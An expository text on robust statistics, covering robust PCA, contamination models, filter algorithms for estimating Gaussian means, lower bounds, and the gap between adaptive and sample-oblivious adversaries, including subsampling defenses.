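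The *nuclear norm* ‖L‖* is the sum of the singular values of L, which are the sizes of the perpendicular rank-one pieces that make it up. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so minimizing their sum favors low rank, just as minimizing the sum of absolute entries favors sparsity. The weight λ is 1/√n, so the analyst has nothing to tune.

The split is ambiguous if L is itself sparse. A matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, so that entry could belong to L or to S. To exclude such cases, Candès and colleagues require *incoherence*, meaning that the weight of L is spread over many rows and columns. A rank-one matrix has entries s·uᵢvⱼ, where s is its singular value and u and v are vectors of length 1. It is incoherent with parameter μ if no uᵢ² or vⱼ² exceeds μ/n and no |uᵢvⱼ| exceeds √μ/n. A matrix whose entries all have the same size has μ = 1, while for a matrix with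 a single nonzero entry, the first condition alone requires μ to be at least n. For rank r, each row of the matrices of left and right singular vectors may have squared length at most μr/n, and a similar limit applies to the inner products of left rows with right rows.

If the positions of the errors are uniformly random, the method recovers L exactly with high probability. This holds for ranks up to a constant times n/(μ(log n)²) and for corrupted fractions up to some small constant. In tests on matrices with up to 3,000 rows, where the rank was 5% of n and 10% of the entries were corrupted, the relative error was about two parts in a million.

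The guarantee is much weaker if an adversary chooses the positions, even if the adversary is not allowed to corrupt whole columns. Candès and colleagues compare their theorem with a condition by Chandrasekaran and others that does not assume randomness. For a perfectly spread rank-one matrix with 10,000 rows, that condition allows at most eight errors in any column.

Surveillance video shows the problem with errors that corrupt whole rows. Candès and colleagues stacked 200 frames from an airport camera as the columns of a matrix, with one row per pixel. The method separated the walking pedestrians from the background, but it left one motionless person in the background because that person covered the same pixels in every frame, corrupting entire rows.

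### Positions, signs and independence from the signal

Random error positions don't guarantee that L can be recovered when most entries are corrupt, even if the errors are independent of L. If every entry of L is 1 and errors of +1 fall on a random 60% of the entries, the data could equally come from a matrix of twos with errors of −1 on the other 40%, the same ambiguity as with the ten thermometers.

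Random signs remove the ambiguity by making the errors symmetric. In *Dense Error Correction for Low-Rank Matrices via Principal Component Pursuit* (2010), Ganesh, Wright and colleagues assume random signs as well as random positions. They prove that principal component pursuit then recovers L for any corrupted fraction below one, if n is large enough and λ is adjusted to that fraction. In simulations with rank-one matrices of 1,600 rows, the method tolerated 35% corruption with the λ from the theorem and 75% with a λ five times as large.

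*Low-rank Matrix Recovery from Errors and Erasures* (2011) proves a similar result for matrices with most entries missing, and also allows a limited number of errors in chosen positions. When no entries are missing, the clean fraction must be at least of order √(μr/n)·(log n)³. This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With a million rows, rank one and μ = 1, the expression is about 2.6. Since a fraction cannot exceed 1, the condition can be met only if the unspecified constant is small.

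Candès and colleagues need no assumption about the errors' signs because they consider only small corrupted fractions. Their proof starts with random signs on a fraction 2ε of the entries, then deletes every error whose sign disagrees with a fixed pattern. About half of the errors remain, in random positions and with the pattern's signs. Deleting errors can't make the method fail, so a guarantee for random signs at 2ε implies one for any fixed signs at ε. This argument can't cover corrupted fractions above one half, because 2ε can't exceed 1.

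The same limit applies to Nguyen and Tran's theorem. In their abstract, they claim recovery "even if nearly 100% of the measurements are corrupted", and they place no condition on the signs or sizes of the errors. But suppose β has one nonzero entry, equal to 1, and the error in each corrupted measurement equals the number by which A multiplies that entry. If 60% of the measurements are corrupted, those 60% all fit a value of 2, and only 40% fit the true value of 1. The more detailed version of the theorem allows a corrupted fraction of 0.9 times an unspecified constant, and this example shows that the constant must be well below one.

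The table lists the assumptions behind each exact-recovery result. In every row, the errors can be of any size, and their sizes can depend on the signal.

| Setting | Positions | Signs | Corrupted fraction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, Gaussian design | adversary sees the design first | adversary sees the design first | below 23.9% |
| Regression, Gaussian design | fixed before the design | fixed before the design | any below 100% |
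| Face model | random | random | any below 100% |
| Robust PCA | random | any fixed pattern | up to a small constant |
| Robust PCA | random | random | any below 100% |

Robust PCA can succeed even when the errors depend on the signal. Their signs can be copied from the low-rank matrix L, although this should make the errors harder to tell apart from L. Candès and colleagues tested this with 400 × 400 matrices, and the method succeeded over a range at least as broad as with random signs. When errors are a small minority, their random positions protect L. In regression, the rows can be in any fixed order because the Gaussian covariates are already random.

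### Adding ordinary noise

Real measurements also have small errors in the entries that nobody corrupted. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) proved in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* that a modified version of the method tolerates them, with an error proportional to the noise. But if the noise in each clean entry is at most ζ, the bound on the typical error per entry is of order nζ, which for a matrix with 10,000 rows is about 10,000 times the noise.

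d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers*, greatly reduce this factor by combining the Huber loss with a nuclear-norm penalty. They assume that the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, and that each is at most ζ in size with probability at least α. If no entry of L is larger than B, the typical error per entry is of order

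(ζ + B)·√(r/n)/α.

With 10,000 rows, rank one, 10% inliers and ζ = B = 1, the error bound is about 0.2, ignoring constants. The estimator is consistent as long as α shrinks more slowly than √(r/n). The limit on the largest entry replaces incoherence, so the theorem covers some matrices whose weight lies in only a few rows. However, the error bound grows with B, so for matrices with very large entries it can be worse than Zhou and colleagues' bound.

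No estimator can work with a much smaller inlier fraction. Suppose L is an n-by-n matrix of rank one with entries of ±1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The singular value of L is n, while the largest singular value of the noise is about 2σ√n. Once σ is well above √n, no estimator can recover L. For n = 10,000, √n is 100, and when σ is 100, only about 0.8% of the errors are smaller than 1 in magnitude. d'Orsi and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(r/n) on the inlier fraction for every rank r, even when L is incoherent.

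They use the same approach for sparse regression, where only k of the d coefficients are nonzero. The estimator minimizes the Huber loss plus a multiple of Σ|bⱼ|, and its squared error is of order

k·log d/(α²n).

With 10,000 covariates, ten nonzero coefficients and 10% inliers, the sample size must be well above k·log d/α², or about 9,200. Without sparsity, it must be well above d/α², or 1 million. In the sparse case, a million observations keep the bound useful down to an inlier fraction of about 1%.

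The penalty forces the difference between the estimate and β to be nearly sparse. The loss therefore needs enough curvature only in nearly sparse directions, which far fewer observations can guarantee. The rate is again essentially optimal.

As in ordinary regression, the errors must be independent and symmetric if the design is fixed, but not if the covariates are Gaussian. A fixed design must also be well-spread, though only in nearly sparse directions.

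## How much worse is strong contamination than Huber contamination for a Gaussian mean?

With unlimited computing time, strong contamination is worse by at most a constant factor. An analyst can estimate a Gaussian mean from n observations in d dimensions with error of order √(d/n) + ε under either model. Known polynomial-time algorithms also achieve error of order ε under Huber contamination when n is large, but under strong contamination their error is of order ε√log(1/ε).

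The clean observations are vectors of d numbers with an unknown mean μ. Unless stated otherwise, they have *identity covariance*, which means a variance of 1 in every direction. The table uses natural logarithms and omits constants.

| Corrupted fraction ε | Factor √log(1/ε) | Fast algorithms, Huber | Fast algorithms, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.021 |
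| 0.001 | 2.6 | 0.001 | 0.0026 |

The factor grows very slowly as ε shrinks, reaching only 3.7 when one observation in a million is corrupted. At realistic values of ε, the omitted constants can matter just as much.

### Limits for every algorithm

As in regression, a Huber adversary can make two different means produce identical data if the total variation distance between the clean distributions is at most ε/(1 − ε). The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* shows that under total variation contamination the distance can be as large as 2ε, because the adversary can turn both distributions into their average, which is then only ε from each. For small ε, the unavoidable error is therefore about 1.25ε under Huber contamination, about 2.5ε under total variation contamination, and at least that large under strong contamination.

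In one dimension, the median meets both limits. With ε = 0.01, a Huber adversary who puts every outlier on the high side moves the median to about the 50.5th percentile of the clean data, which is 0.013 above μ. An adversary who also deletes 1% from the low side moves it to the 51st percentile, 0.025 above μ. The survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) says the median "completely resolves" the one-dimensional problem, even under strong contamination.

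In d dimensions, *Tukey's median* avoids the factor √d in the error of coordinate-by-coordinate medians. It is the point that maximizes the smallest share of the data on either side of any hyperplane through it. Its error has the optimal order √(d/n) + ε, but known methods for computing it take time exponential in d.

### Filtering by variance

In high dimensions, outliers can be impossible to recognize one at a time. If d = 10,000, a genuine observation lies about 100 from μ, because its squared distance is a sum of 10,000 terms that average 1. An adversary can place 1% of the data at the same distance, all in one direction. Together these outliers move the sample mean by 1, although each is an ordinary distance from μ.

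These outliers do show up in the variance, which rises from 1 to about 100 in their shared direction. The chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, from the same textbook, gives the general rule. If a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by δ in some direction, those points lie about δ/ε away on average, so they add at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. Outliers in random directions mostly cancel out, so the analyst can leave them in.

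*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced an algorithm based on this idea, the *filter*. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Discard observations that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Find the direction in which the remaining data have the largest variance.
3. If that variance is at most 1 + Cε·log(1/ε), for some constant C, return the sample mean.
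4. Otherwise, remove points that lie far out in that direction, using a cutoff that should remove more outliers than inliers, and return to step 2.

Finding the direction is a standard eigenvector computation, so the filter runs in polynomial time. Its error is of order ε√log(1/ε) under strong contamination, given enough data.

In *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020) get error of the same order by reweighting observations instead of removing them. Their method repeatedly chooses weights that minimize the largest variance in any direction, with a cap on each weight. It works for ε up to about 0.28, and one version doesn't require ε as an input.

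The filter can't just use a stricter threshold. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives an example in which every outlier is √log(1/ε) from the mean. The outliers move the mean by ε√log(1/ε) but raise the variance to at most 1 + ε·log(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, they are 2.15 standard deviations from the mean, and about 1.6% of the inliers lie farther out on the same side, so a cutoff there would remove more inliers than outliers. This attack only adds data, so the basic filter has the larger error under Huber contamination too.

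### Using many directions at once

Under Huber contamination, the analyst can do better by reducing the variance to 1 + Cε in every direction. The inliers contribute about 1 − ε to this variance, so the outliers can add only about (C + 1)ε. Outliers that move the mean by δ add δ²/ε, so δ can be at most about √(C + 1)·ε.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do this in polynomial time. After running the basic filter, the algorithm counts the perpendicular directions in which the variance still exceeds 1 + Cε.

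If there are more than about log(1/ε) such directions, the algorithm measures each point's combined distance from the center across all of them. An inlier may be far out in one direction, but it is very unlikely to be far out in many. In a single direction, 4.6% of inliers have a squared distance more than four times the average. In ten directions combined, fewer than 2 in 100,000 do. The algorithm can therefore remove distant points while losing few inliers, and then count the directions again.

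If only a few directions remain, the algorithm can search them by brute force. It takes the median of the data along each of a fine grid of directions, and each median confines μ to a narrow slab. The slabs overlap in a small region, and the algorithm returns roughly the center of the smallest ball that contains that region. The search takes time exponential in the number of directions, but with about log(1/ε) directions this is only a power of 1/ε. In the other directions, the sample mean is accurate enough.

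The algorithm must limit how many inliers it removes, because discarding a fraction ε of them from one tail would do the same damage as an adversary who deletes data. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore keep the loss to about a fraction ε/log(1/ε) of the inliers, which moves the inliers' mean by less than order ε.

For small ε, the final error can be reduced to about 1.8ε, while no algorithm can do better than 1.25ε. However, the proof assumes a sample of order d⁶/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁴ observations.

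The 2023 algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues, mentioned for regression in the section on matched responses, reduces this to about d/ε², or 10,000 observations. It is also much faster. The 2017 algorithm always projects the data onto the directions of largest variance, so an adversary can place many outliers perpendicular to those directions, where they are not removed in that round. The newer algorithm draws directions at random, with a preference for those of large variance. If the draws are repeatedly nearly parallel, a few directions must dominate, so the algorithm sets one of them aside and continues with the rest. It needs only a few rounds, and the 2017 algorithm then handles the few directions that were set aside.

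### What deletion hides

An adversary who can delete data can move the mean without raising the variance. The table shows the effect of several attacks on a standard normal distribution with ε = 0.01 and unlimited data.

| Attack | Shift of the mean | Variance | Shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1% at −1 | −0.010 | 1.00 | −0.013 |
| Add 1% at −5.4 | −0.054 | 1.28 | −0.013 |
| Delete the top 1% | −0.027 | 0.94 | −0.013 |
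| Delete the top 1% and add 1% at −2.74 | −0.054 | 1.00 | −0.025 |

The second and fourth attacks move the mean by the same amount. The second raises the variance by 28%, while the fourth leaves it at exactly 1, so no test based on variance can detect the fourth attack.

The top ε fraction of a Gaussian lies on the order of √log(1/ε) standard deviations above the mean. Deleting it moves the mean by order ε√log(1/ε) and lowers the variance by order ε·log(1/ε). The adversary can then add outliers until the variance is back to 1. An ε fraction of outliers that moves the mean by δ adds about δ²/ε to the variance, so these outliers can move the mean by another amount of order ε√log(1/ε).

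The median moves by only 0.025 under the fourth attack, so the data still contain the information needed for a better estimate. The difficulty in high dimensions is finding the direction in which to take the median. The brute-force search can't help, because the variance no longer narrows down the directions.

Deleting a small fraction of the points in every region does much less harm than deleting all the points in a tail. Under the realizable contamination that Diakonikolas and colleagues studied in 2026, every region keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its clean probability. The observed data are therefore also Huber-contaminated, and the fast algorithms achieve error of order ε.

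### Evidence that fast algorithms can't do better

Higher moments can expose the fourth attack, which gives the data a third central moment of about −0.24, while a Gaussian has zero. But an adversary can evade these tests too, and in high dimensions there are many moments to check. Data with 1,000 dimensions has about 500,000 second moments, 167 million third moments and 42 billion fourth moments.

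Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, turned this into an SQ lower bound. To reach an error of order ε, an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or at least one answer with a tolerance of about

d^(−c·log(1/ε)^(1/4)),

for some constant c. They also proved a bound of this kind for every error of order ε·log(1/ε)^a with a below one half. In this sense the basic filter is the best possible fast SQ algorithm.

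As in the hard example for covariate-dependent responses, the adversary hides one direction by matching moments. Here the clean mean is of order ε in that direction. The adversary changes the density along it by a small polynomial, which removes probability at some values and adds it at others. With the right polynomial, the first k moments match those of a Gaussian with mean zero, where k is log(1/ε)^(1/4) up to a constant factor.

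Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also gave a slower algorithm that extends the filter to higher moments and reaches error of order ε. Its sample size and running time are about d^(C·√log(1/ε)) for some constant C, times a factor that depends only on ε. They proved that if a corrupted one-dimensional Gaussian approximately matches about √log(1/ε) moments of a reference Gaussian, their means differ by at most order ε. The algorithm removes outliers until the moments match in almost every direction, then searches the few remaining directions by brute force.

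The gap between the fast and slow algorithms is superpolynomial only as ε tends to zero, because for any fixed ε the slower algorithm runs in time polynomial in d. At ε = 0.001, log(1/ε)^(1/4) is 1.6 and √log(1/ε) is 2.6, so whether the exponents are large depends mostly on the unknown constants. The lower bound is good evidence that no single polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough, but it is weak evidence about what is practical at 1% corruption.

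*Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) supports the same conclusion by proving a related bound for sum-of-squares algorithms, a powerful family of convex optimization methods. Both proofs hide a non-Gaussian direction by matching moments, so the two bounds are not fully independent evidence.

### Deletion without sight, and sight without deletion

The SQ bound already holds for total variation contamination, so deletion without sight of the sample is enough to cause the difficulty.

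The 2017 algorithm covers the opposite case, where the adversary inspects all the good observations before adding εn bad ones but can't delete anything. The paper calls this model "strong contamination", although the term now usually allows deletion. The algorithm still achieves error of order ε. The table gives the errors of the best known polynomial-time algorithms.

| | Can only add data | Can add and delete data |
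|---|---|---|
| Never sees the sample | ε (Huber) | ε√log(1/ε) (total variation) |
| Sees the sample | ε | ε√log(1/ε) (strong) |

The extra factor in this problem therefore comes from deletion, not adaptivity. Keeping the data secret would improve these error bounds by at most a constant factor, whereas preventing an attacker from removing genuine records would eliminate the extra factor.

The pattern depends on the task. It doesn't necessarily hold for testing whether a mean is zero, and it fails for the contrived class of distributions that Lechner and colleagues constructed, where an adaptive adversary prevents learning by adding data alone.

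### Weaker assumptions about the clean data

The advantage of Huber contamination also disappears if the analyst knows only that the inliers are *sub-Gaussian*, with tails at least as light as those of some Gaussian. Suppose the data look like a standard normal distribution plus a small lump at √log(1/ε) containing a fraction ε of the data. If the lump is contamination, the true mean is 0. But the lump could also be genuine, since the whole distribution is sub-Gaussian, and then the true mean is ε√log(1/ε). The data look the same in both cases, so no estimator can distinguish them.

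The lump raises the variance slightly, but Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in 2017 that the larger error is unavoidable even in one dimension with a known variance of 1. An error of order ε is possible for sub-Gaussian distributions that are symmetric and smooth near the center, if their tails in many directions combined are light enough. Symmetry makes the median a good estimate of the mean, as the brute-force search requires.

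When the covariance is also unknown, an algorithm in the 2017 paper learns both the mean and the covariance with an error of order ε if the adversary can only add data, but its running time grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε. According to the 2023 paper, SQ and low-degree bounds suggest that fast algorithms need about d² observations to get the error in the mean below order √ε, whereas about d are enough with unlimited computing time when ε is fixed.

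Sparsity reduces the amount of data needed. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that reaches error of order ε with about k²·log d/ε² observations when at most k entries of μ are nonzero. With 10,000 dimensions, ten nonzero entries and ε = 0.1, that is about 92,000 observations, compared with 1 million for the general algorithm. With unlimited computing time, about k·log d/ε² observations, or 9,200, would be enough. The 2017 SQ paper gives evidence that fast algorithms can't avoid the factor k², even under Huber contamination.

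A further difficulty arises when the analyst wants a guarantee about the error without knowing ε. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies regions that contain μ with high probability under Huber contamination. Not knowing ε makes the smallest valid region much larger than the error of the best estimate. Small regions are also hard to compute. To get a diameter of order 1/√m, an SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−cm), for some constant c, so halving the diameter multiplies the exponent cm by four. A fast algorithm can estimate the mean to within order ε under Huber contamination, but an analyst who doesn't know ε may be unable to compute a similarly small margin of error.

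## Does seeing the sample help the adversary, and can random subsampling cancel the advantage?

Seeing the sample gives an adversary at most a constant-factor advantage when the task is to estimate a Gaussian mean, but the advantage can be much larger when the task is to decide whether the mean is zero. In principle, an analyst can cancel this advantage by collecting a larger sample and using a random subset of it, but the proven bound on the required sample size is far too large to be practical.

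### Testing whether a mean is zero

Canonne and colleagues study a problem in which each clean observation is a vector of d numbers with variance 1 in every direction. The mean is either zero or a vector of length at least δ in an unknown direction, and the analyst has to decide which. On clean data this takes about √d/δ² observations, far fewer than the d/δ² needed to estimate the mean to within δ.

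If a fraction ε of the data is corrupt, the number of observations needed against a sample-oblivious adversary is

max( √d/δ², dε³/δ⁴, min( d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/δ^(8/3), dε/δ² ) ).

Against an adaptive adversary it is

max( √d/δ², dε²/δ⁴ ).

Both formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors and hold only when ε is well below δ. The second follows from Narayanan's earlier work on testing means under privacy constraints.

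If d = 100 million, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, then √d/δ² and dε³/δ⁴ in the first formula are both 1 million and the minimum is 4.6 million, so the analyst needs about 5 million observations. In the second formula, dε²/δ⁴ is 100 million.

| Task | Adversary never sees the sample | Adversary sees the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Test the mean, unlimited computing time | 5 million | 100 million |
| Test the mean, best known fast algorithm | 100 million | 100 million |
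| Estimate the mean to within 0.1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

The natural test measures the length of the sample mean. With 5 million clean observations, its squared length averages 20 if the true mean is zero and 20.01 if the true mean has length 0.1. Random variation changes the squared length by only about 0.003, so the test can distinguish the two cases. But if the true mean is zero, an adaptive adversary can add one observation in the direction of the clean observations' average. Even if this observation has the ordinary length of 10,000, it raises the squared length by about 0.018, which is more than the 0.01 difference between the two cases.

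An analyst could spot that observation because it lies 10,000 standard deviations out in a single direction. An adversary with 1% of the data can be subtler. If it shifts each of its 50,000 observations just 0.11 standard deviations toward the average of the good ones, together they produce a false signal of 0.01.

A sample-oblivious adversary doesn't know which way the good observations will lean. Any direction it picks in advance will be almost perpendicular to their average, with a correlation of about 1/√d, or 1/10,000, so the same small lean has almost no effect.

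The adversary can still hide a real signal if it knows the true mean, by planting observations shifted in the opposite direction. But if it controls 1% of the data, it has to shift each one by several standard deviations. Canonne and colleagues therefore add a second check, of the variance in the direction of the sample mean. The planted observations raise this variance by about δ⁴n/(εd). Chance variation is about 1/√n, so the increase becomes detectable once n exceeds d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/δ^(8/3), which is one of the terms in the formula.

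Before running these checks, the analyst has to remove groups of planted observations that reinforce one another. A filter that uses all the data may remove good observations in a way that depends on the bad ones, and the test relies on the good and bad observations being unrelated. The analyst therefore splits the data at random, uses one half to find suspicious directions, and discards observations in the other half that lie extremely far out in those directions. The cutoff is high enough that the filter almost never removes a good observation.

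Canonne and colleagues show that the second formula holds even if the adaptive adversary can only add data, so its advantage here doesn't come from deletion. By contrast, when a fast algorithm estimates a Gaussian mean, the known gap comes entirely from deletion.

The advantage seems to disappear when the analyst needs a fast algorithm. The filter for sample-oblivious corruption relies on an exhaustive search. Canonne and colleagues give a quadratic-time test that withstands adaptive adversaries, using about as many observations as the second formula gives. Their low-degree lower bound suggests that no fast test can work with substantially fewer, even under Huber contamination, and an earlier argument based on the planted clique problem supports this. If that is right, a fast test needs about 100 million observations in the example whether or not the adversary sees the data.

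The gap also depends on the analyst not knowing the direction of the mean. An analyst who knew it could ignore every other direction, and d would no longer matter. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study tests between two fully known distributions. They prove that testing against an adaptive adversary who corrupts a fraction ε requires at most a constant factor more samples than testing against an oblivious one who corrupts 1.01ε. But the 1% increase can matter, because for some pairs of distributions a tiny increase in ε multiplies the required sample size by a power of its original value.

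### Running the algorithm on a random subset

In a 2022 conference paper on the power of adaptivity, Blanc and colleagues proposed a general remedy called the *subsampling filter*. If an algorithm needs n observations, the analyst collects a larger number m and runs the algorithm on n of them, chosen at random. The adversary can inspect and corrupt all m, but doesn't know which n the algorithm will use.

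For example, suppose an algorithm takes 10,000 coin flips and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. A sample-oblivious adversary who can alter 1% of the distribution has almost no influence on the answer, which is "yes" about 1% of the time. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and turn over at most 50 coins to force a "yes". But if the algorithm uses a random 10,000 out of a million flips, the number of heads in the subset varies by about 50 either way whatever the adversary does, so the answer is again "yes" about 1% of the time.

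Blanc and colleagues conjectured that subsampling works for every algorithm and every reasonable type of corruption, with m polynomial in n and in the logarithm of the number of possible values of an observation, and they proved two cases of this conjecture.

Statistical query algorithms don't need subsampling. An adaptive adversary can move the average of a fixed function only slightly further than an oblivious one can, because the average over a large sample is very predictable. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 queries with a tolerance of 0.01. Ignoring constants, about 5 million observations are enough to answer them all with 99% probability, and the same formula applies to clean data. The test based on the length of the sample mean isn't a statistical query algorithm, because the squared length depends on products of pairs of observations.

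Blanc and colleagues showed that when the adversary can only add data, m of order n⁴·log|X|/p² is enough, where |X| is the number of possible values and p is the permitted change in the algorithm's success probability. The algorithm receives only n observations, so the proof can represent any planted data by a short list of about n²/p planted points. The number of such lists doesn't depend on m, while the chance that a given list does unusual damage falls exponentially as m grows, so for large m it is unlikely that any list does.

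This argument fails for deletion. An adversary can delete half of a sample of m observations in about 2^m ways, and the effect of each deletion depends on which observations the sample contains. As m increases, the number of possible attacks grows as fast as each attack's chance of success falls.

Blanc and colleagues describe a 2021 paper by Deng and others on selecting relevant covariates with the Lasso, a method for sparse regression. In some settings, the Lasso often chose the wrong covariates when an adversary added data after seeing the sample, but succeeded when the adversary had to choose the additions in advance. The theorem for added data implies that subsampling would prevent these errors.

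Blanc and Valiant later proved the general conjecture. Their theorem compares an adaptive adversary with the sample-oblivious adversary that has the same cost function. Let K be the largest number of values, including the original, that the adversary may give to any one observation. If

m = C·n⁴(ln K)²/p⁴

for some constant C, then subsampling makes the two adversaries equivalent in the following sense. Take any yes-or-no question about the algorithm's output, such as whether its error is below 0.1. The highest probability of a "yes" that the adaptive adversary can achieve against the subsampled algorithm is within p of the highest that the oblivious adversary can achieve against the original. The same is true of the lowest probability.

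The required sample is enormous. For n = 1,000, the factor n⁴ alone is a trillion. With p = 0.1 and C taken as 1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ observations if the adversary can only flip a binary label (K = 2), and about 5 × 10²² if it can replace 100 covariates stored in 32 bits each (K = 2³²⁰⁰). So the theorem settles whether a polynomial increase is enough, but it isn't a practical guide to how large a sample to collect.

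The factor 1/p⁴ is very large when failures must be rare. If the permitted failure probability p is one in a million, the factor is 10²⁴. In their 2025 paper on nasty noise, Blanc and colleagues avoid this factor for algorithms that learn to classify. Normally, an analyst would train several classifiers on separate batches and choose the one that does best on held-out data, but an adversary who sees everything can corrupt the held-out data to favor a bad classifier. They prove that a more careful way of combining the classifiers works, and that the sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

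### Why a random subset is enough

An adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one almost exactly, so the hard part of Blanc and Valiant's proof is showing that some oblivious adversary can do as much damage to the original algorithm as the adaptive one does to the subsampled version.

An oblivious adversary can't always imitate an adaptive one directly. Suppose the clean data are fair coin flips and the adversary may change half of them. After seeing the sample, an adaptive adversary can turn every flip into heads or every flip into tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Two flips drawn from the result always match, and are equally likely to be two heads or two tails. An oblivious adversary can't produce this pattern because it has to choose one distribution, from which the flips are drawn independently.

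However, the oblivious adversary could reproduce the pattern exactly by tossing a coin in advance to choose between a distribution that always gives heads and one that always gives tails. The damage from this randomized strategy is the average of the damage from its two options, so at least one of them does as much damage as the adaptive adversary.

The general proof constructs a similar randomized strategy for any adaptive adversary. It uses the distribution of the other observations in the corrupted sample, given the values of k observations chosen at random. Each possible set of k values gives the oblivious adversary one option. For this to work, two conditions must hold.

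The other observations must be nearly independent of one another, since an oblivious adversary can produce only independent data. The *pinning lemma* shows that they are, once enough of them have been revealed. If the remaining observations still depended strongly on one another, revealing more would keep reducing the uncertainty about the rest, and that uncertainty is limited. After k are revealed, the remaining dependence among n observations is of order n√(ln K/k).

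The distribution of the remaining observations must also be one that the oblivious adversary is allowed to produce. It meets this condition on average over all samples, but revealing too much can single out unusual samples. In the extreme case, revealing everything leaves a distribution concentrated on m specific values, which may be very far from the clean distribution. The resulting error is of order n√(k·ln K/m).

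These requirements determine the sample size. To keep the dependence below p, k must be about n²·ln K/p². To keep the second error below p as well, m must be about n²k·ln K/p², which equals n⁴(ln K)²/p⁴.

### How much extra data is unavoidable?

Mean testing shows that no method can avoid a polynomial increase in sample size. When δ and ε are both close to 1/√d, a task that takes n observations against an oblivious adversary takes about n^(4/3) against an adaptive one, so 1,000 observations become about 10,000.

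Blanc and Valiant give an example with a larger gap. Suppose a machine draws numbers uniformly from an unknown subset of {1, …, M}, and the analyst wants to estimate the size of that subset. On clean data, the analyst can estimate it from repeats, because the first repeat usually appears after about √k draws if the subset has k numbers.

An oblivious adversary who deletes half the distribution can at most double the probability of each remaining number, so repeats still appear after roughly √k draws. But an adaptive adversary can look at the sample and delete every number that appears more than once. As long as the sample is small compared with k, fewer than half of the draws are repeats, so the adversary can delete them all. The analyst then sees only distinct numbers, which look the same whether they come from a large subset or a somewhat smaller one. If M is a million, the analyst needs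 about a thousand draws in the oblivious case and about a million in the adaptive case, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In the worst case, subsampling therefore requires an initial sample whose size is at least quadratic in n. The theorem's upper bound grows as n⁴, and the gap between the two bounds remains open.

The sample must sometimes grow with K as well. Blanc and Valiant, extending a construction from the 2022 paper, describe an algorithm that outputs "yes" only if every observation is similar to at least one other. In a high-dimensional space, random observations are rarely similar to any point chosen in advance, so an oblivious adversary can't make the algorithm output "yes". But an adaptive adversary can plant points that are each similar to many genuine observations. If m is too small, almost every genuine observation in the random subset is still similar to a planted point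 there. To prevent this, m must be at least n·ln K/(ln n)², up to a constant. For n = 1,000 and the 100 covariates in the earlier example, that expression is about 46,000.

If the number of possible values is infinite, subsampling may not work at all. Lechner and colleagues constructed a class of distributions that is learnable when an oblivious adversary adds data, but not when an adaptive one does. In each distribution, some observations are random members of a finite set, and a rare "indicator" observation identifies that set. On clean data, the learner waits for an indicator and then knows the whole distribution.

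An oblivious adversary can plant false indicators, but the sets they indicate will usually fail to match the other observations. An adaptive adversary sees the sample before choosing what to plant. If the true set is huge, it plants an indicator for a much smaller set that contains every member in the sample. If the true set is the small one, it plants an indicator for the huge set. In both cases the learner sees both indicators and can't tell which is genuine. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the class contains sets large enough for this attack to work at any sample size. This is consistent with the subsampling theorem, whose bound is infinite when K is infinite.

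Real data have finite precision, so K is finite in practice. The example is better evidence about the theorem's limits than about likely attacks.

### What subsampling can't fix

Subsampling doesn't reduce the corrupted fraction. If 1% of a million observations are corrupted, a random thousand will contain about ten corrupted ones, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 23,000. The algorithm must therefore already withstand a sample-oblivious adversary at the same ε. Least squares does not, even on a random subset.

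Subsampling also doesn't turn sample-oblivious corruption into design-oblivious corruption. Suppose 60% of a million rows come from the forger's file, with a slope of 7, and the rest follow the true slope of 2. A random thousand rows will contain about 600 forged ones, give or take 15, and those rows still form a line of slope 7. The subset keeps every response together with its covariates, so any connection between the errors and the covariates survives. Subsampling therefore can't restore the Huber-loss estimator's ability to tolerate a corrupt majority. Shuffling the responses among the rows would break the connection, but it would also destroy the information about β.

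Subsampling also leaves the adversary able to delete data. It reduces strong contamination to total variation contamination, not to Huber contamination, so it can't help a fast algorithm reach an error of order ε for a Gaussian mean. It doesn't close the gap between malicious and nasty noise either when the input distribution is fixed.

Finally, subsampling throws away data. With ten covariates and σ = 1, the sampling error of a good regression estimate is about 0.003 for a million rows and 0.1 for a thousand. Many estimation problems already have algorithms that withstand adaptive adversaries using all the data, and those are the better choice. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who are unsure which contamination model applies should try subsampling. That seems reasonable for an algorithm with no guarantee against adaptive adversaries when data is plentiful.

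### Voting over many subsets

Some defenses against data poisoning also divide up the data, but they train many models and combine their predictions. These defenses don't require the starting algorithm to be robust, but they protect against only a limited number of bad records, while the subsampling theorem allows a fixed fraction of the records to be bad.

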